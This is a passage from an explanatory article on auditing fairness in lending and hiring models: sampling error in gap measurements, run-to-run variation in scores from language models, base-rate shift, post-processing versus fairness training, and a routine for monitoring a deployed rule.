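| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |

The smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be. With 100 positive cases in that group, the margin of error can't fall below ±7.8 points, however much data the bank has on the other group.

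These margins cover only the error in the check. The bank also chose its thresholds from a sample, so a rule with no gap in that sample usually has one in the population. If the bank used 100 positive cases from one group and 1,000 from the other, the population gap has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A check on fresh data of the same size adds an equal amount of error, which raises the standard deviation of the measured gap to 5.9 points. The bank would then measure a gap of more than five points about 40% of the time, even if nothing had changed since it set the rule.

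How much held-out data a tolerance of five points needs depends on what the bank wants to establish. For a TPR near 80% and equal numbers of positive cases in each group:

- About 490 per group give a margin of ±5 points, which is enough only if the measured gap happens to be zero.
- About 1,100 per group give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 75%.
- About 1,350 per group give an 80% chance of confirming that the gap is below five points when there is no real gap.

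With the base rates in the lending example, getting 1,350 positive cases in each group takes about 2,250 applicants from group 1 and 3,400 from group 2. If only one person in ten has the positive outcome, it takes 13,500 applicants from each group. Equalised odds also requires enough people with the negative outcome to check the FPR.

Many fairness studies use far less data. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) tested several fairness methods on the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation with 10,000 different divisions of the data. The measured gap in true positive rates between age groups varied more across divisions than accuracy did, so a conclusion drawn from one division may not hold in another.

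One way to show the uncertainty in a measured gap between groups is to report a range of plausible gaps. The method draws many sets of underlying rates that could have produced each group's counts of true and false positives and negatives, then calculates the gap for each set. Ten-fold cross-validation needs a further adjustment because its training sets overlap, which makes the ten results partly repeat each other. Under a common approximation, 1,000 cases then carry about as much information as 526 independent ones.

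A fixed limit on the gap also treats small and large groups alike. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that such a limit gave inconsistent verdicts on training and test data. It also describes a "no-power" zone of groups too small to show discrimination, however large the measured disparity. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used simulated medical data with 15 ways of grouping patients and found a moderate rank correlation (0.56) between the size of a gap and how often it reached statistical significance. The correlation rose to 0.78 after they divided each gap by the smallest one the data could reliably detect.

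Corrections can still work on new data despite sampling error. In the same simulations, separate thresholds for each group reduced the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps in all 48 held-out tests, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating each group's scores reduced it in only 19 of the 48. However, the gaps were large to begin with, and Roy and colleagues built the data themselves. Showing that a small remaining gap is within a tolerance takes much more data than showing that a large gap has shrunk.

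The operating points that a rule can reach by flipping yes-or-no predictions depend on each group's error rates, which differ between samples. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, point out that a solution that can be reached on test data may not be reachable on the training data. A lender therefore can't assume that the best flip rule it finds on one sample is available on another.

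### Scores that change between runs

A language model used as a scorer may give the same applicant different scores on different runs, whereas a conventional credit model normally gives the same score every time. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 CVs from 11 occupations, with seven runs on identical inputs. Two were OpenAI's language models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The others, Jev and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text.

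The table shows how often a CV's "fit" or "not fit" label differed from its most common label. It also shows how much of each job's top five changed compared with a shortlist based on the average scores.

| Model | Labels that differed | Shortlist places that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| Jev | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

Shortlists changed more than labels partly because the language models gave coarser scores, which produced more ties at the cutoff.

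People near a cutoff are the most likely to get a different decision when the model is run again. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports running Jev five times on the same items. On one set, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that repeated calls to five decision models nearly always gave the same choice, but warns that results that depend on a probability threshold carry some extra noise.

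Random variation between runs can hide bias. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin to a CV, between 24.5% and 50% of GPT-6 Luna's original top-five candidates dropped out of the top five, depending on the detail added. Running the model again on the same input changed 29.6% of the places. An auditor who compared one run with the added detail to one without it could easily mistake this variation for discrimination, or miss real discrimination because of it.

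A group correction can work despite this noise. If the employer sets its thresholds on scores from single runs and also scores each new applicant once, both sets of scores are equally noisy, and the groups' error rates should still match on average. The rates can differ if the employer sets the thresholds on averages of seven runs but scores new applicants with single runs, because single-run scores are more spread out. Even when the group rates are equal, some applicants' results depend on which run they got.

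A change of hardware or software can also alter scores. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records and threshold fixed and changed only how computers carried out the calculations. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, all 204,204 decisions from a small language model matched the 64-bit reference on each of three different processors. A faster, less precise setting changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another, and the two groups of people affected only partly overlapped. A decision can change only if the calculation error is larger than the distance between the score and the threshold.

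Compressing a model can have a much larger effect. When Zhang and Chu ran a larger language model in a compressed 8-bit format, it selected 54% of people instead of 45% at the same threshold. It also passed a fairness audit that the uncompressed model had failed. The audit's limit was five points, and the gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, while the equalised-odds gap fell from 5.2 to 3.9. But compression had in effect lowered the threshold, and when they selected the same number of people as before, the compressed model failed on demographic parity. In every case where a different configuration changed a pass or fail at the fixed thresholds, the original result was already uncertain because the limit lay within its margin of sampling error.

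### When only the base rates change

A fixed rule keeps equalised odds when the groups' base rates change and nothing else does. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assuming that the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same among people with the same group and outcome. In the lending example, good borrowers in group 2 may become rarer, but they must still look like the earlier good borrowers, and defaulters must look like the earlier defaulters. The scores of good borrowers and of defaulters then have the same distributions as before, so the same share of each passes the threshold, and the TPR and FPR don't change.

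Other rates mix the two sets of people together, so they depend on the base rate. The approval rate, for example, is

base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Suppose group 2's base rate falls from 40% to 20% while group 1's stays at 60%. The table shows three rules from earlier sections, each of which originally closed the gap it targeted.

| Rule | Rate it equalises | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
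| Equalised-odds rule with lotteries | TPR and FPR | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Demographic-parity rule with 65% approved in each group | Approval rate | 0 | 5.8 points |
| Common threshold of 0.7 | Share of approved people who repay | 0 | 20 points |

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful rule can't keep demographic parity under two sets of base rates unless the changes offset each other exactly. Their formula contradicts their remark that parity is preserved if every base rate changes in the same proportion. If both groups' base rates halve in the example, the second rule approves 53.8% of group 1 and 59.2% of group 2.

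A rule can continue to meet its fairness criterion and still become a bad rule. The equalised-odds rule made a $2,000 profit on the original 200 applicants. When group 2's base rate falls to 20%, the repayment rate among the people it approves in that group drops from 64% to 40%, and the bank loses $4,000 overall. The scores are also out of date, since a score of 0.6 in group 2 now means a 36% chance of repayment.

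If the law or a policy requires demographic parity, the bank has to adjust the thresholds to the new base rates. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that estimates those rates without waiting for outcomes. In a test on the Adult income data, it cut the gap in approval rates from 18.9 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In simulated data, restoring demographic parity increased the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps from 2.9 to about 15 points. Asiaee and Aryan created the shifts in both tests by changing how many people came from each group and outcome, which guaranteed that their assumption held. The results therefore confirm the algebra but don't show how often real populations meet the assumption.

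### Changes that break the guarantee

Credit risk is one of the settings that Asiaee and Aryan offer as an example, but a recession could easily violate their assumption. Suppose the same people in group 2 apply for loans as before, but half of those who would have repaid lose their jobs and default, whatever their score. The base rate falls from 40% to 20%, just as it would if good borrowers had become rarer among the applicants. The effect on the equalised-odds rule is different:

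| Group 2 | Before | Good borrowers become rarer among applicants | Half the good borrowers now default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| TPR | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 28.3% |
| Approval rate | 33.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Base rate estimated from approvals | 40% | 20% | 40% |

In the last column, some defaulters have good credit histories, and the model still approves them. If group 1 is unaffected, this creates an FPR gap of 8.3 points, so equalised odds fails.

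The bottom row shows a danger for monitoring. For a yes-or-no decision, one of the paper's estimates of the base rate amounts to

(approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where the TPR and FPR come from the old data. It is exactly right when good borrowers become rarer among applicants. When existing good borrowers start to default, approvals don't change, so the estimate stays at 40% and gives no warning.

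Several other changes break the guarantee in the same way:

- A competitor attracts the best-scoring good borrowers in one group.
- A credit agency starts recording an input, such as rent payments, differently.
- The bank redefines default as 60 days late instead of 90.
- The bank updates the model, or compresses it.

The distribution of scores among people with the same group and outcome can change, and a change that affects the groups differently creates a gap between their error rates.

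The mix of groups can also change, such as when a bank expands into a new region. If the people within each group are similar to those before, a fixed rule keeps each group's approval and error rates the same, along with any parity between groups. The overall approval rate still changes if the groups' rates differ. If two groups have approval rates of 80% and 40%, the overall rate can be anywhere in between, depending on the groups' relative sizes.

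*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this fact to define fairness as stability. A rule satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups, and equal opportunity exactly when its overall TPR doesn't. The method trains 30 models on data reweighted to represent different mixes, then combines them so that the chosen rate stays close to a target across a range of mixes. It offers a statistical guarantee for every mix in the range and doesn't need an applicant's group at decision time.

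They trained the method on census data from California and tested it on 11 other states. In every state, its rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the target than any competing method's. The rates of the post-processing and constrained-training methods fell below the target in states with a high proportion of White residents. The method's own rate still varied somewhat, because people in the same racial group differ from state to state. The guarantee doesn't cover such differences, and it wouldn't cover the recession described above.

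### Would retraining have done better?

A rule that passes on new data may still lose more accuracy than necessary. In a large comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that building fairness into training had no advantage over adjusting thresholds afterwards, once the methods were compared fairly. This was the strongest evidence on the question as of 2024, although many researchers have assumed that training for fairness gives better results.

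They trained 11,000 models on six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Five datasets came from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and involved tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance. The sixth came from a survey of medical spending. They used four standard types of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods that alter the data or the training, which gave 20 combinations. They tried 50 settings for each combination in each experiment. The main experiments compared four racial groups and aimed for equalised odds.

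According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers often applied post-processing until the gap was exactly zero, while the competing methods left a gap and so kept more accuracy. The methods also started from different models, so one could do better just because its underlying scores were better.

To fix the first flaw, they wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate group thresholds for any permitted gap. To fix the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and chooses group thresholds for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model could be without the constraint.

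Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and a fairness-trained model is 78% accurate with a gap of five. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 80%, the first model has the better scores for post-processing. To compare the two on equal terms, one can post-process the first model until its gap is also five points and check whether its accuracy is above or below 78%.

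In each experiment, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then post-processed that model for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results on separate test data. On every dataset, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within the margin of error. One of the better methods of training for fairness also took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

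The result still leaves a role for fairness methods in training. On three of the five census tasks, the winning scores came from a model trained with one. Those methods helped by producing more accurate scores, which group thresholds then turned into fair decisions. The result fits the theory described earlier, in which post-processing is nearly optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities. It covers only tabular data, where standard models already predict well, and it assumes that the decision-maker may use each person's group. The researchers excluded two popular datasets, COMPAS because of errors in how it was collected and German credit because it is small, old and wrongly coded.

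A bank can run the same check before it decides to retrain:

1. Train ordinary and fairness-trained candidates on one part of the data.
2. Unprocess them on a second part, and keep the one with the most accurate scores, or the lowest cost if errors cost different amounts.
3. Post-process that model to the permitted gap.
4. Compare it with the fairness-trained candidates on a third part.

### Comparisons since 2024

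*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still states the older view that methods applied during training typically achieve the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness.

Some newer results favour training. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a penalty added during training with equalised-odds post-processing on the Adult data, using men and women as the groups.

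| | Accuracy | AUC | Equalised-odds gap | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | 83.3% | 90.2% | 2.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Post-processing | 80.3% | 84.4% | 2.1 points | 5.8 points |

Three points of accuracy is a substantial difference when the equalised-odds gaps are nearly the same. But the post-processed model also has a much lower AUC, which could reflect weaker scores before post-processing or information lost to random decisions. Unprocessing would help to tell which. One small dataset is also much weaker evidence than the six that Cruz and Hardt used.

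Chai and colleagues propose a compromise for neural networks that keeps most of the trained network and retrains only its last layer, with an adjustment for each group. They prove that this improves on the post-processing methods they compare it with, and report better trade-offs on four datasets. Part of their criticism of post-processing applies only to rules that flip decisions at random. They show that combining flips with threshold changes gives higher accuracy for the same equalised-odds gap, which is another reason to work from scores.

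Training can also make post-processing more effective. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) trains a model so that later changes to group thresholds reduce accuracy less. An organisation can then tighten or relax the permitted gap between groups without retraining. In the paper's tests, this approach beat ordinary post-processing and was competitive with methods that train a new model for every setting. The paper studied only demographic parity, and applying its rule still requires knowing each person's group.

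The best method also depends on what the organisation can do and what it wants to measure. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) see little practical value in a single ranking, so their benchmark, *ABCFair*, covers ten methods and seven fairness criteria. For example, some methods produce decisions and others produce scores for a person to read, and a method designed for one may do badly at the other.

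Their benchmark includes a dataset of 856 pupils with both people's guesses about school results and the actual results. Researchers can train a model on the biased guesses and test it on the actual results. The usual comparisons, including that of Cruz and Hardt, test accuracy against the same kind of label that the model learned from, so a method that corrects bias in those labels can appear less accurate.

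If the decision-maker doesn't know or may not use people's groups, separate thresholds are unavailable and Cruz and Hardt's finding doesn't apply. Some training methods need group membership only during training, and a few post-processing methods also work without it at decision time. Taturyan and colleagues compared their method with one method of each kind. On COMPAS, theirs gave the best trade-off of the three for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. On the Adult data, the three differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point under equal opportunity, but theirs lost the most accuracy under demographic parity. Retraining is therefore worth testing, but no method is clearly best, and using group data only in training doesn't remove the legal objections described earlier.

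### A monitoring routine

A bank that puts a rule into use should log the following for every decision:

- the score, the group if the bank may record it, the thresholds, any random number used in a lottery, and the decision
- the versions of the model and its software, the hardware and the numerical precision
- the outcome, once known, and the definition of the outcome that the bank used

The bank doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a TPR calculated only from approved applicants is always 100%. One solution is to approve a small random share of the refused applicants and give their outcomes extra weight. Suppose 10,000 people from group 2 apply under the equalised-odds rule, with the original base rate and loans of the size used earlier. Approving 2% of those refused would mean about 133 extra loans and a net loss of about $56,000, and would give an estimate of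 the group's TPR with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Approval rates and score distributions are available immediately, so the bank can recompute them for each group every month. It should also rescore a fixed file of test cases after any change to the software or hardware. The TPR and FPR gaps take longer to measure. The credit data described earlier counted defaults over 18 to 24 months, so a bank using a similar definition will always be measuring decisions about two years old. It should report these gaps with confidence intervals, pooling several months if a group is small.

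Frequent checks lead to false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Control charts, which add up small deviations until they pass a limit, are a common solution, but the limit is hard to set. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random population they had generated than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one population didn't work for another. The bank should set its limit by resampling its own past data, and check it again when the mix of applicants changes.

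| What the bank finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval for a gap is beyond the tolerance | Refit the rule on recent cases |
| The interval includes the limit | Keep the rule for now and collect more cases |
| A group's approval rate or scores shift | Look for the cause, and refit if the rule must satisfy demographic or predictive parity or no longer covers its costs |
| Defaults rise among approved people but approval rates don't change | Check the FPR gap as soon as possible, because equalised odds may have failed |
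| Decisions on the fixed test file change after an update | Hold back the update until the bank has tested the rule on the new scores and, if necessary, refitted it |
| The bank replaces the model, changes an input or redefines the outcome | Refit and repeat all the tests |

Refitting introduces new sampling error. With 100 positive cases in one group and 1,000 in the other, the real gap under refitted thresholds has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, even if the old thresholds were nearly perfect. A bank that refits after every small fluctuation may therefore widen the gap.
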